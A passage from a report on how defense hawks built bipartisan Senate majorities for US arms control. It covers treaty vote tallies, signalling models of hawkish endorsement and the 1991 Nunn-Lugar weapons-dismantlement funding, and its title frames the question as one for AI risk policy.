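# How defense hawks won bipartisan support for US arms control, and whether they could do so for AI risk

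## What must an arms control agreement win in Washington?

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy. The limits are often partial. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the air, in space and underwater but allowed them underground. New START, which Barack Obama signed with Russia in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, according to *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty* (Congressional Digest, 2010). In the years between, presidents of both parties signed about a dozen more agreements with Moscow. Most of them passed Congress with large majorities in both parties, and politicians known for wanting a strong military often argued for them.

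A president who has Moscow's signature still needs votes at home. How many he needs, and whose, depends on the legal form he picks.

### Three routes through Congress

The most demanding form of agreement is a treaty. Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and the House of Representatives has no vote on it. With all 100 senators present, that means 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty that the other 66 want. Absences slightly reduce the number needed. The roll call in the Congressional Record (2010) lists 97 senators voting on New START, so 65 votes would have been enough, and the treaty got 71. After the Senate gives its advice and consent, the president, not the Senate, ratifies the treaty.

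Senators can also attach demands. If they change a treaty's text, the president has to reopen it with the other government, so they usually put their demands in the resolution of ratification, the document they vote on. The Senate defeated every attempt to amend the text of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty but added instructions for the president to the resolution, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. For New START, the Senate attached fourteen conditions binding on the president. One required him to report every year on whether Russia was complying. Another required him to certify, before the treaty took effect, that he intended to modernize or replace American nuclear bombers, missiles and submarines.

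An executive agreement is an international deal that the president can conclude without the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs. If he wants Congress to approve it, a simple majority in each chamber is enough. Richard Nixon used both forms in 1972, after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). He sent a treaty on missile defenses to the Senate, and he sent the Interim Agreement, a five-year limit on new long-range missiles, to both chambers as an executive agreement. The political scientists Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, report that the Interim Agreement passed 88–2 in the Senate and 329–7 in the House, so Nixon hardly needed the lower threshold. They expect Democratic presidents to find executive agreements more tempting as the parties grow apart. Congress may still have to pass laws or provide money to carry out an agreement.

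The remaining route is ordinary legislation. Congress can pay to make the country safer from another state's weapons even if no treaty requires it. On November 25, 1991, the Senate consented to a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. According to the U.S. Senate's list of votes, it also voted that day on an amendment by Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, to let the Defense Department use its resources to destroy Soviet nuclear and other weapons. The treaty needed a two-thirds vote, while the amendment needed only a majority. But Congress votes on spending repeatedly, so a program's supporters have to keep winning those votes.

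### The people whose agreement matters

The president has the advantage of knowing more than almost anyone in Congress about the talks and the other side's weapons, but he also has to manage his own government. *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler, 2001) lists the State and Defense Departments, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Staff and the intelligence agencies as having expertise and a stake in arms control, and notes that coordination among them sometimes broke down altogether.

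The most important vote in the Senate belongs to the pivotal senator. If all 100 senators lined up from most to least willing to approve a treaty, the 67th would be pivotal, because his vote would decide whether it passed. Two days after the 1978 elections, Madeleine Albright, who then handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, counted the votes Jimmy Carter would need for his strategic arms treaty, SALT II. According to her memo, which Kreps and colleagues quote, the White House had to hold every vote it had and win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. In December 2010 the Democrats and the two independents who sat with them numbered 58, so the pivotal senator for New START was bound to be a Republican.

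Few senators can judge warhead counts or inspection rules for themselves, and many rely on the members of two committees. The Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings on a treaty and votes on whether to send it to the full Senate; it sent SALT II forward by only 9–6 in November 1979. The Armed Services Committee oversees the forces that a treaty would cut. It can hurt a treaty's chances even without formal authority over it, and in December 1979 it issued a report condemning SALT II. In 1988, Secretary of State George Shultz returned to Geneva to settle points with the Soviet foreign minister before the final debate on the INF Treaty, because the Armed Services and Intelligence committees had raised questions.

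Senators also want to hear from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, that a deal is safe. Their chairman at the time, General John Shalikashvili, recommended on their behalf that the Senate consent promptly to START II, a 1993 treaty cutting long-range warheads. A senator read his testimony into the Congressional Record (1996) just before the vote. Kreps and colleagues consider the Joint Chiefs' backing necessary but not always sufficient; Carter had it for SALT II and still lacked enough support. They also point out that presidents can choose like-minded officers for these posts, which ought to make a senator discount the advice somewhat.

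Voters matter less than one might expect, because a senator has a good deal of freedom when the public has heard little about a treaty. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the New START vote, in which a majority of Americans favored the treaty but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it.

### Hawks and doves

In Washington usage a hawk is someone who will give up more domestic spending for military advantage and who distrusts rivals' promises. A dove puts domestic needs and the reduction of arms first. Kreps and colleagues make the part about spending exact. In their model each politician judges a level of military effort by the formula

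U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military and f is the rival's share. The term 1 − m is what remains for everything else at home. The fraction m / (m + f) is the country's portion of whatever the two rivals are contesting, and g is how much the politician cares about that portion. A higher g means a more hawkish politician. If the rival spends a tenth of its resources on arms, the formula implies that a politician with g = 0.4 would like to spend a tenth as well, while one with g = 0.9 would like to spend a fifth.

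Their model represents distrust separately, as a belief about whether the rival will keep its word. This is useful because a person can have one trait without the other. A senator, for example, can want a small army and also think the Russians cheat.

The labels follow party only loosely. Democrats have generally been friendlier to arms control, but two of the most influential hawks in the Cold War Senate, Sam Nunn and Henry Jackson of Washington State, were Democrats. Jackson backed John F. Kennedy's test ban in 1963, spoke for the hawks of both parties in 1972, and by 1979 was comparing SALT II to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Carter's aides wrote in January 1979 that Nunn's "conservative credentials" made him one of the few senators who could answer Jackson.

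Senators' hawkishness is hard to measure. Kreps and colleagues have no hawk–dove scale, so they use scores that place politicians from left to right by their voting records. Those scores put Nunn slightly to the left of the pivotal senator on SALT II, though nobody at the time would have called him a dove. Partisanship adds to the problem, because a no vote meant to deny the other party's president a victory is recorded the same way as one from a senator who thinks the treaty is dangerous.

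### How the Senate voted

| Agreement | What it limited | Signed by | Senate vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests above ground | Kennedy (D), 1963 | 80–19, 1963 | 83% | 76% |
| Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Johnson (D), 1967 | 88–0, 1967 | 100% | 100% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | Johnson (D), 1968 | 83–15, 1969 | 88% | 80% |
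| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Missile defenses | Nixon (R), 1972 | 88–2, 1972 | 98% | 98% |
| Interim Agreement (SALT I) | New long-range missiles | Nixon (R), 1972 | 88–2, 1972 | 96% | 100% |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Size of underground tests | Nixon (R), 1974 | 98–0, 1990 | 100% | 100% |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Size of non-military blasts | Ford (R), 1976 | 98–0, 1990 | 100% | 100% |
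| SALT II | Long-range missiles and bombers | Carter (D), 1979 | No floor vote | – | – |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | Reagan (R), 1987 | 93–5, 1988 | 98% | 91% |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | Tanks, artillery, aircraft | G. H. W. Bush (R), 1990 | 90–4, 1991 | 100% | 90% |
| START I | Long-range weapons | G. H. W. Bush (R), 1991 | 93–6, 1992 | 98% | 88% |
| START II | Long-range warheads | G. H. W. Bush (R), 1993 | 87–4, 1996 | 100% | 91% |
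| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All nuclear tests | Clinton (D), 1996 | 48–51, 1999 (rejected) | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty (SORT) | Deployed long-range warheads | G. W. Bush (R), 2002 | 95–0, 2003 | 100% | 100% |
| New START | Deployed long-range warheads and launchers | Obama (D), 2010 | 71–26, 2010 | 100% | 33% |

The shares count only senators who voted yes or no, and the New START row counts the two independents with the Democrats. The table is adapted, with corrections, from one in Kreps and colleagues. They date the START I vote to 1994, when a Democrat was president, but the Senate voted on October 1, 1992 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress*, 1992), and President George H. W. Bush welcomed the vote that day (*Statement on Senate Ratification of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, 1992). START I took effect in 1994. A similar mistake probably explains their date of 1970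 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Senate approved in 1969 and which came into force a year later. They also date the vote on conventional forces a year too late.

Their table gives the Moscow Treaty vote as 94–0 in 2002, while their text gives it as 95–0 in March 2003. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) confirms 95–0, on March 6. Their table also dates the signing of New START to 2009 and puts Democratic support at 90 percent. In fact, Obama signed it on April 8, 2010, no Democrat voted against it, and 13 of the 39 Republicans who voted supported it. This report relies on them alone for the tallies and party shares for the agreements before 1988 and for the two test treaties not approved until 1990, and for the party shares for the INF and conventional forces treaties.

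Democratic support never fell below 83 percent, and from 1972 on it never fell below 96 percent. Bipartisan support has therefore depended mostly on Republican votes, which have varied widely. At least 88 percent of the Republicans voting approved each agreement signed by a Republican president, but for the five signed by Democrats, the figures were 76, 100, 80, 7 and 33 percent.

These five votes, each on a different agreement, are thin evidence that Republican senators trust only Republican presidents. START II complicates the pattern, because Bush negotiated it but Bill Clinton was in office and asking for consent when 42 of the 46 Republicans voting approved it. Presidents and party leaders also have some control over which treaties reach a vote. SALT II, where hawkish Democrats mattered a great deal, never got one. The vote on the test ban was nearly delayed. The USIS Washington File's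 *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) describes a failed effort by leading members of both parties to postpone it, most likely until 2001.

Individual senators are harder to classify as supporters or opponents of arms control than the percentages suggest. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, was one of only four senators to oppose START II, yet he voted for the Moscow Treaty seven years later. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, supported START I, START II, the Moscow Treaty and New START, but he voted against the test ban in 1999 (Congressional Record, *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote*, 1999).

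### Security arguments and hawkish speakers

One common explanation for the big majorities is that supporters argued for arms control on national security grounds, and that hawks made the argument. These two claims need separate tests.

National-security framing means arguing for a policy because it protects the country from enemies or catastrophe, rather than on moral, humanitarian or economic grounds. The claim is that senators and voters who would be indifferent to an appeal to peace will respond to an appeal to safety. A messenger effect is a change in support caused by who makes an argument, when the argument itself stays the same. The claim here is that a hawk can persuade people with an argument that would fail if a dove made it.

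START II shows how easily the influence of a speaker's military rank can be confused with that of his argument. General Shalikashvili testified that the treaty would "make our Nation more secure." After the vote, Clinton, a Democratic president, made the same argument in his *Statement on Senate Ratification of the START II Nuclear Arms Reduction Treaty* (1996), saying it would make "every American" more secure. If Shalikashvili's testimony moved any senators, we cannot tell from the 87–4 vote whether they responded to his rank or his reasoning. Senators might also have voted the same way if no hawk had spoken, because they approved of the treaty's terms, felt at ease about Russia in 1996, or followed their party leaders.

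If the framing won the votes, anyone can use it, but if the messenger did, advocates need actual hawks on their side, and hawks may want something in return. Separating the two effects would require different people to make the same argument, or the same person to make different ones, with everything else held constant. Such comparisons are rare in politics, so the evidence has to come from close study of particular fights and from experiments. The question for both is how many votes, if any, hawks won for these agreements that other people making the same case would have lost, and whether hawks could do as much for agreements on AI risk.

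## Why might a hawk's endorsement persuade when a dove's does not?

Richard Nixon made his name as an anti-communist, and in February 1972 he went to Beijing to improve relations with communist China. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader of the Senate, said, "Only a Republican, perhaps only a Nixon, could have made this break" (quoted in History News Network, 2012). The idea became the saying "it takes a Nixon to go to China." The Wilson Center's *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China*, which disputes the saying, lists other common examples. Ronald Reagan pursued détente with Mikhail Gorbachev a few years after calling the Soviet Union an evil empire, and Menachem Begin, a hard-line Israeli prime minister, made peace with Egypt.

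Even the original example is open to doubt. A National Review article (2012) argues that the American consensus on isolating China had collapsed several years before Nixon's trip, so a liberal Democrat could also have met Mao Zedong without angering Middle America. We can't check this, because no Democratic president tried. The Reagan and Begin examples have the same weakness as evidence, since in each case we see only the hawk's attempt. Scholars have therefore devoted much of their work to the reasoning behind the saying and the conditions under which a hawk would succeed where a dove would fail.

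### An informed speaker with a known bias

*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) sets out the standard account. Leaders know more about foreign affairs than voters do because they have specialists and classified reports. When a dove proposes an agreement with a rival, voters can't tell whether he proposed it because conditions are right or would have done so anyway. When a hawk proposes the same agreement, voters can rule out the second explanation. People reason the same way about a mechanic who advises against a repair he could have charged for.

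The economists Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) formalized this reasoning in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* An earlier draft, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995), has a simple version in which voters decide by referendum. Restated for hawks and doves, the model assumes that conditions in the world can be good for compromise, bad for it, or ordinary, and that good and bad conditions each have probability p. The leader sees the conditions and proposes a conciliatory policy, a tough one, or nothing. Voters see only the proposal and who made it.

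In equilibrium, where no one can do better by changing only their own behavior, a hawkish leader proposes conciliation only when conditions are good, while a dovish leader, who likes conciliation, also proposes it when they are ordinary. Voters who hear the proposal from a hawk can therefore be certain that conditions are good. If they hear it from a dove, the probability that conditions are good is only p / (1 − p). When p is one in five, that is 25 percent, and voters reject the proposal.

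This result needs three things to hold:

- Good conditions must be good enough to overcome a hawk's distaste for compromise.
- Each leader's bias must be strong enough to guide him in ordinary times.
- Good conditions must be fairly uncommon, with p below one third. Otherwise voters would have reason to believe the dove too.

A hawk who endorses arms control is believable because he is recommending something he normally dislikes. He has no special credibility when he asks for more missiles, and a dove who asked for them would be more believable. Cukierman and Tommasi say that credibility depends on the combination of policymaker and policy.

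The draft also has a version with elections, in which acting against type is an advantage only for large and rare policy changes. Moderate policies still come mostly from the party one would expect. Opening relations with China might be such a large and rare change, but it is less clear that a modest limit on warheads would be.

Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, draw another distinction, between political disputes over information, where people could agree if they all had it, and disputes over values, which no information will settle. A hawk's endorsement can help only with the first kind. A senator who worries that Moscow will cheat might listen to a hawk who has read the intelligence, but one who objects to any limit on American weapons has no reason to.

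Hawks can also have an electoral reason to seek agreements. In *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005), as Goldfien reports, Kenneth Schultz noted that when the leader of a hawkish party pursues diplomacy, he moves toward the political center, where he may pick up votes. Doves can have the opposite incentive, to take tougher positions so that opponents cannot call them soft. But if a hawk can win votes by making peace, voters should be a little less sure that he is doing it because the rival is trustworthy.

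Goldfien's own contribution is the argument that a hawk's credibility matters most for leaders who answer to an electorate that knows less than they do. Gorbachev, a dove, did not face competitive elections, so he could act on his preferences. Some dictators answer to senior officials, but those officials tend to know foreign affairs well and don't need a hawk to vouch for a deal. Goldfien also thinks that a dove's eagerness can help abroad, and that it made Gorbachev an attractive partner for Reagan.

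Scholars do not always agree on who counts as a hawk. Cukierman and Tommasi's draft lists Egypt's president Anwar Sadat among the hawks who made peace, while Goldfien counts him as a dove. If scholars can choose the label after the event, they can make almost any peace agreement fit the saying.

### The ratification premium

Kreps and colleagues apply this reasoning to arms control and ask what a dove must give up to win approval, rather than whether he can win it. They write that Hubert Humphrey could also have gone to China if he had beaten Nixon in 1968, but "his ticket would have been more expensive."

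Their model has three American players: the president, the pivotal senator and an endorser. An endorser is a legislator or former official with inside knowledge and defense credentials, from whose approval less informed colleagues conclude that a deal is safe. In the model he is always a legislator. The game then runs as follows:

1. Chance determines whether the rival will keep its side of a deal. The president and the endorser know the answer. The pivotal senator has only an estimate of the probability.
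2. The president proposes a treaty. The size of the rival's cut is given, and he chooses the American one. The rival accepts if the American cut reaches some minimum.
3. The endorser decides whether to endorse the treaty.
4. The pivotal senator sees what the endorser did and votes.
5. If the treaty passes, the United States makes its cut. A trustworthy rival does the same, and an untrustworthy one keeps its forces as they were. If the treaty fails, nobody cuts anything.

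Each American player then judges the result by the formula given earlier, in which a higher g means a more hawkish player. A president is also hurt politically if the Senate rejects his treaty, and senators from the other party may gain from his defeat.

### A worked example

Suppose, using this report's own illustrative numbers, that both states spend 0.25 of their resources on arms and a treaty would cut both to 0.16. If the rival cheats, it stays at 0.25 while the United States cuts to 0.16. The American share of whatever they are contesting then falls from a half to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.25), or about 0.39.

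| Player | g | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.64 | 1.070 | 1.160 | 1.090 |
| More hawkish president | 1 | 1.250 | 1.340 | 1.230 |
| Pivotal senator | 1.5 | 1.500 | 1.590 | 1.425 |
| Endorser | 2 | 1.750 | 1.840 | 1.620 |

Everyone prefers the treaty if the rival complies, but the last column shows that they differ if the rival cheats. The dovish president still gains (1.090 against 1.070), because he values the money saved at home more than the ground lost abroad. He would sign either way, so senators learn nothing from his signature about whether the rival will comply. The more hawkish president would lose by signing if the rival cheated (1.230 against 1.250), so if he signs, senators can infer that he expects the rival to comply. The dividing line between the two sorts of president is at g = 0.82.

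The pivotal senator gains 0.090 from a treaty that the rival keeps and loses about 0.075 from one it breaks, so he votes yes only if he is at least about 45 percent confident that the rival will comply. Suppose he starts at 40 percent. The more hawkish president's signature makes him certain of compliance, so he votes yes. The dove's signature leaves him at 40 percent, so he votes no, even if the dove knows that the treaty is perfectly safe.

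Strictly speaking, the published model excludes these two presidents. In their appendix, Kreps and colleagues assume that nobody wants to spend more on arms when the rival spends less, which requires g to be more than four times the rival's share, or more than 1 here. Under this assumption, presidents who would cut arms without a treaty can exist only if the United States outspends its rival. The same contrast appears in that case. If the United States spends 0.30, the rival spends 0.20 and the treaty cuts each by 30 percent, a president with g = 0.9 gains from a treaty the rival breaks (1.251 against 1.240), while one with g = 1.2 loses (1.405 against 1.420).

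### Five types of president

Kreps and colleagues sort presidents by how deeply they want to cut arms. The two thresholds that matter are the smallest American cut the rival will accept and the deepest cut the pivotal senator would approve if he were sure the rival would comply.

| President | What he wants if the rival will comply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Will not go as far as the rival's minimum | No treaty |
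| Moderate hawk | Would like to cut less than the rival's minimum, but will accept it | Treaty at the rival's minimum |
| Moderate | A cut between the rival's minimum and the senator's limit | Treaty at the level he prefers |
| Moderate dove | A cut deeper than the senator's limit | Treaty at the senator's limit |
| Dove | A cut deeper than the senator's limit, and would go to that limit even if the rival cheated | Depends on the endorser |

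The three presidents in the middle of the table would all refuse the treaty if they knew the rival would break it. Their signatures are therefore enough proof for the Senate, which approves the treaty whether or not the endorser supports it.

This qualifies the saying about Nixon in two ways. A true hawk never makes a deal, because no deal the rival would accept is worth it to him. And a moderate dove has no trouble being believed, though he has to settle for a smaller cut than he would like. The credibility problem arises only for presidents who would make the cut whatever the rival did.

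### Why a bought endorsement can still persuade

A dove of that kind needs someone else to vouch for the treaty. The endorser can do so because he knows what the president knows and, by assumption, would never want the cuts if the rival were going to cheat. If he endorses the treaty without getting anything in return, the pivotal senator can be sure it is safe.

An endorser who is somewhat more dovish than the pivotal senator will endorse any safe treaty the senator would approve, so the senator loses no good treaties by requiring that endorsement. But specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues. Kreps et al. cite research showing this for members of the armed services committees in both chambers. A hawkish endorser may withhold his support from a safe treaty just because it cuts more than he wants, so the senator can't tell whether an unendorsed treaty is dangerous. If the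 senator approved such treaties anyway, a dove could get unsafe ones through too, so the senator has to reject some good ones.

A dovish president with nothing to trade can propose a small cut that the endorser likes, or propose a deeper one and risk defeat. If he can offer a concession on another issue, usually defense spending, he can use this "side payment" to gain support for the agreement. Kreps and colleagues call the extra side payment that a dovish president must make the "ratification premium."

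According to the model, senators shouldn't ignore an endorsement even when they know the president bargained for it, because the endorser demands more in return for backing an unsafe treaty.

In the worked example, the endorser belongs to the other party and values a defeat for the president at 0.12, while the pivotal senator has no such motive. A safe treaty is worth 0.09 to the endorser, so he needs a payment of 0.03 to make up for the rest of the lost political victory. An unsafe treaty would leave him 0.13 worse off in addition to losing him that victory, so he would want about 0.25. If the pivotal senator sees a payment of 0.03, he can conclude that the treaty is safe, because the endorser would have refused that amount for an unsafe one. He would vote no if he saw a payment of 0.25.

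Winning over the pivotal senator directly would take larger concessions than winning an endorsement, because he does not know whether the rival will comply. To show him that the treaty was safe, the president would have to offer more than a president with an unsafe treaty would be willing to give. The endorser already knows whether the rival will comply, and needs only enough to prefer this treaty to none. The pivotal senator also benefits from the endorsement, since a hawkish endorser will usually bargain for an outcome closer to what the senator wants.

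All this depends on senators seeing the payment, an assumption Kreps and colleagues state openly. The model also requires senators to know roughly what the endorser would have demanded in return for endorsing an unsafe treaty, which is a lot to ask when senators' own colleagues admit that they have no time to master the details. A senator who demands a lot in return for supporting a safe treaty could look very much like one who has doubts about it.

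The model does not specify what a dovish president gives the endorser in return for support. Kreps and colleagues think that a favor unrelated to defense would look unseemly and would undercut the endorser's claim that the package is safe. More military effort in an area the treaty does not cover avoids both problems, but it offsets part of the cut. In their appendix they show that a dove under this system negotiates the cuts that someone halfway between him and the endorser in hawkishness would choose. A president may also decide that the endorser wants too much and risk the vote without the endorsement. Kreps and colleagues test the argument on the SALT treaties, the Moscow Treaty and New START.

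### Polarization, and what the model leaves out

Polarization makes matters worse for a dove in two ways. The pivotal senator becomes more hawkish relative to a Democratic president, and senators in the other party gain more from the president's defeat. In the model, both have the same effect, because a partisan senator behaves exactly like a more hawkish one with no partisan motive.

The effect can be large. If the pivotal senator in the example gained 0.05 from the president's defeat, he would need to be about 76 percent confident of compliance to vote yes, instead of 45 percent. If he gained more than 0.09, he would vote no even if he were certain of compliance.

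As the senator's limit falls, a Democratic president whose views have not changed can go from being a moderate dove to a dove, and so lose credibility. Kreps and colleagues expect endorsers to demand more from such presidents in return for their support, and the treaties to contain smaller cuts. Hawks may not make up for this loss, because Cukierman and Tommasi find in their 1995 draft that policies against type become less likely as the parties move further apart.

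Kreps and colleagues leave voters out of their model, few of whom follow arms control closely. They also leave out interest groups, because few lobby on the subject and those that do are mostly ideological. They contrast this with trade, where many groups lobby Congress and supply it with information. On trade, a president may have to satisfy more people, and he has less information that Congress lacks. The model should therefore work less well on issues where powerful industries have a stake.

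The rival in the model does not bargain either. If it did, a president might use his hawkish Senate as a reason to demand better terms from it, and so need fewer side payments at home. Kreps and colleagues reply that an endorser can always ask for more after the president has signed. A rival might also refuse a treaty if it expected the side payments to fund new American weapons, but Kreps and colleagues note that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending increases that Carter and Obama offered.

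### If hawks keep making peace, why does anyone still call them hawks?

Kreps and colleagues themselves raise an objection to the Nixon-to-China argument. If hawks have an advantage in making peace, they should do it often. Voters would eventually notice, stop thinking of them as hawks, and stop taking their support for an agreement as a sign that it was safe.

A dovish president who agrees to new military programs to win support for his treaty may end up with a larger total military effort than a moderate dove would have, even though his treaty cuts more. Voters are more likely to hear about the treaty than about the programs, so they still see him as a dove. Polarization strengthens this effect because he must agree to more military spending to win support, and so more spending goes unnoticed.

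This is a better explanation of why Democrats keep their reputation than of why Republicans keep theirs. Cukierman and Tommasi could reply that hawks propose big compromises only in rare conditions, so voters rarely have reason to revise their opinion. But Republican presidents signed nine of the fifteen agreements listed earlier, so such compromises were not especially rare. An endorser's reputation is probably at less risk. If he supports a treaty and gets a bigger defense budget in return, his colleagues have new evidence that he is still a hawk.

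## How did Nunn and Lugar win money to dismantle Soviet weapons, and keep it?

In November 1991 Sam Nunn twice asked Congress to let the Pentagon spend money on dismantling Soviet weapons. He withdrew the first proposal on the 13th because too many members of both parties opposed it. On the 25th the Senate approved a revised version 86–8. Nunn was a hawk and argued from American security both times, so those two things were not enough on their own to win approval. Richard Lugar, his Republican partner in the second attempt, usually gets much of the credit for its success, but several other things also changed in those twelve days.

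### The billion-dollar package

Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at a conference in Budapest in August 1991 when hard-line communists took Mikhail Gorbachev captive. The coup collapsed within days, and Nunn flew to Moscow and asked Gorbachev whether he had kept full control of the nuclear arsenal throughout. Gorbachev did not answer, Nunn told Budjeryn in *Sen. Sam Nunn* (2017). When Nunn visited NATO bases in 1974 and 1975, officers had told him in confidence about drugs, alcohol and low morale among the American troops guarding tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for the battlefield. He attributed those problems to the Vietnam War. Soviet soldiers were now guarding far more weapons than those troops had, while their country was losing its empire.

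He and his staff began work on a bill on the plane home. Les Aspin, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had meanwhile proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid, and the two men merged their plans. According to a 2010 National Defense University case study by Paul Bernstein and Jason Wood, excerpted in Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), the package would have helped Moscow move, store and dismantle nuclear and chemical weapons. It also covered humanitarian aid, the conversion of arms factories to civilian work, environmental cleanup at military sites, and training and housing for officers leaving the Soviet missile forces.

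In early November Nunn and Aspin put the package into the annual defense bill while a committee from both chambers was reconciling the House and Senate versions. The committee accepted it largely on party lines, although John Warner, a Virginia Republican, later said he was among the first to support a version of the idea.

It was a bad month to ask for foreign aid because the economy was weak and Harris Wofford, a Democrat, had just won an upset Senate election in Pennsylvania by talking about needs at home. Conservative Republicans attacked the package first, but Democratic leaders were also accusing President George H. W. Bush of neglecting Americans for foreigners. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill*, colleagues in both parties told Nunn they agreed with him but their constituents wanted help for Americans first. Nunn replied that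 reducing the Soviet threat was the best way to free Pentagon money for schools and health care. He and Aspin also asked Bush for a statement of support. The administration said only that it had "no objection" to letting the president use Pentagon funds for this, and Nunn gave up until early the next year, when he planned to try again, though he expected election-year politics to make it harder.

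### Twelve days in November

On November 19, Ashton Carter, a Harvard specialist in nuclear weapons, briefed Nunn and Lugar on *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a new study of what could happen to the Soviet arsenal if the country broke up. Carter then worked on a bill with both senators' staffs. On November 21, Nunn and Lugar invited 16 senators to a breakfast to discuss the problem, and the next day they made their case in a Washington Post op-ed. By November 25, they had 24 other senators as sponsors.

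Soviet visitors were making the same case in person. Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, said he and other senators who followed arms talks had hosted a group of Soviet scientists under the deputy minister of atomic energy. The scientists asked for technical and financial help to dismantle weapons Moscow had already agreed to give up. Stevens found them "very, very compelling." In a dissertation that Soskis summarizes, Sara Zahra Kutchesfahani concludes that the Soviets did more than anyone to convince the key senators that there was a crisis.

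The sponsors attached their amendment to a bill allowing the Pentagon to give NATO allies surplus tanks and artillery that it would otherwise have had to destroy under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Joseph Biden, who managed the bill, said that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had asked for it (Congressional Record, *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act*, 1991). To veto the amendment, the president would therefore have had to veto a bill that his own Pentagon wanted.

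All 52 Democrats who voted supported the amendment, along with 34 of the 42 Republicans. A few hours later the Senate voted 87–7 for a second amendment, by David Boren and William Cohen, which let Bush use military aircraft to take food and medicine to Soviet cities.

Accounts of these votes give three different sums. The weapons amendment allowed the president to spend up to $500 million, and the airlift amendment allowed another $200 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* gives the total. Congress cut the weapons money to $400 million before the bill became law in December. The Department of War's *Carter*, a report on the program's 25th anniversary, uses that figure, as do most later accounts.

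### What had changed

| | Nunn-Aspin, withdrawn November 13 | Nunn-Lugar, passed November 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Two Democrats | A Democrat and a Republican |
| Amount | $1 billion | Up to $500 million, plus $200 million in a separate amendment |
| What it would pay for | Weapons work, humanitarian aid, factory conversion, cleanup, officers' training and housing | Destroying, moving and guarding weapons |
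| Source of the money | Defense budget | Defense budget |
| Who would decide on spending | The president | The president, once Congress had appropriated the money |
| How it reached the Senate | Inside a defense bill from a conference committee | As an amendment with its own debate and vote |
| Expert evidence | Nunn's and Aspin's own inquiries | The Harvard study and briefings as well |
| White House position | "No objection" | No opposition, but no clear support before the vote |

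Nunn told the Senate that the money would come from the Defense Department and not from domestic programs. The same was true of the package that failed, so the source of the funds can't explain why senators changed their minds. Nunn did, however, agree to make the spending depend on an appropriation, after Robert Byrd, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the Appropriations Committee, said that Nunn's original wording would in effect have earmarked Pentagon funds. Byrd then offered an addition urging the negotiators on an emergency spending bill to provide the money before Congress went home.

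The narrower content looks like a better explanation. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, said they had removed humanitarian aid and the retraining of soldiers and arms workers. What remained was much easier to describe as a defense measure. But the Senate voted for the food airlift on the same day by a slightly larger margin, so by then most senators can't have objected to humanitarian aid itself. Splitting the package may have mattered as much as shrinking it, because a senator who disliked one part could still vote for the other.

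Both of these changes altered what senators were voting on, so neither is a messenger effect. The op-ed and the advance consultation were also mostly ordinary legislative work, since they let Nunn and Lugar explain the proposal and adjust it before the vote.

The Harvard study is harder to classify. It gave senators new information, but from independent experts with no bill to pass, which may have made the information more believable. Soskis leaves open how much of the research went into the law itself. The Congressional Record provides part of the answer. Nunn read out the study's main conclusion, which named three dangers:

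- New political authorities might end up holding nuclear weapons in ways that made the weapons unsafe or the world less stable.
- Someone might seize, steal, sell or use a weapon or its components.
- Weapons, parts or expertise might leave the former Soviet Union and help other countries to build arsenals.

The amendment's formal findings list the same three dangers in nearly the same words.

Lugar's support comes closest to a true messenger effect. His floor speech repeated Nunn's three dangers and recommended the same remedy, so his support mattered mainly because of who he was. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat who had backed the idea from the beginning, said that Lugar made the amendment bipartisan and that this was "critical to its adoption." Lugar was not more hawkish than Nunn, and senators who wanted a hawk's assurance that the plan was safe already had Nunn's, so what Lugar added was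 the support of a Republican.

A Republican partner could also help senators who already agreed with Nunn, by making the vote politically safer for them. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, complained that Democrats had been attacking Bush for helping people overseas. If the Senate voted heavily for this money, he said, it would be unfair to criticize the president for spending it. Al Gore, a Tennessee Democrat, agreed that Bush should not have to fear partisan attacks over it. The parties were promising not to use the vote against each other. In the Nixon-to-China models, by contrast, a hawk's approval changes what other people believe about the rival.

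We can't say how many votes Lugar brought. Soskis writes that several senators who had voted against Nunn-Aspin switched sides, but Nunn withdrew that package before the full Senate could vote on it, so there is no earlier count to compare. Events also helped. Ukraine was about to vote on independence on December 1, and Biden reported that the Soviet Defense Ministry had warned five days earlier that the army would defend its installations by force. Still, the failure on the 13th is fairly good evidence that a respected Democratic hawk could not get the proposal passed by himself.

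### The Carnegie Corporation's part
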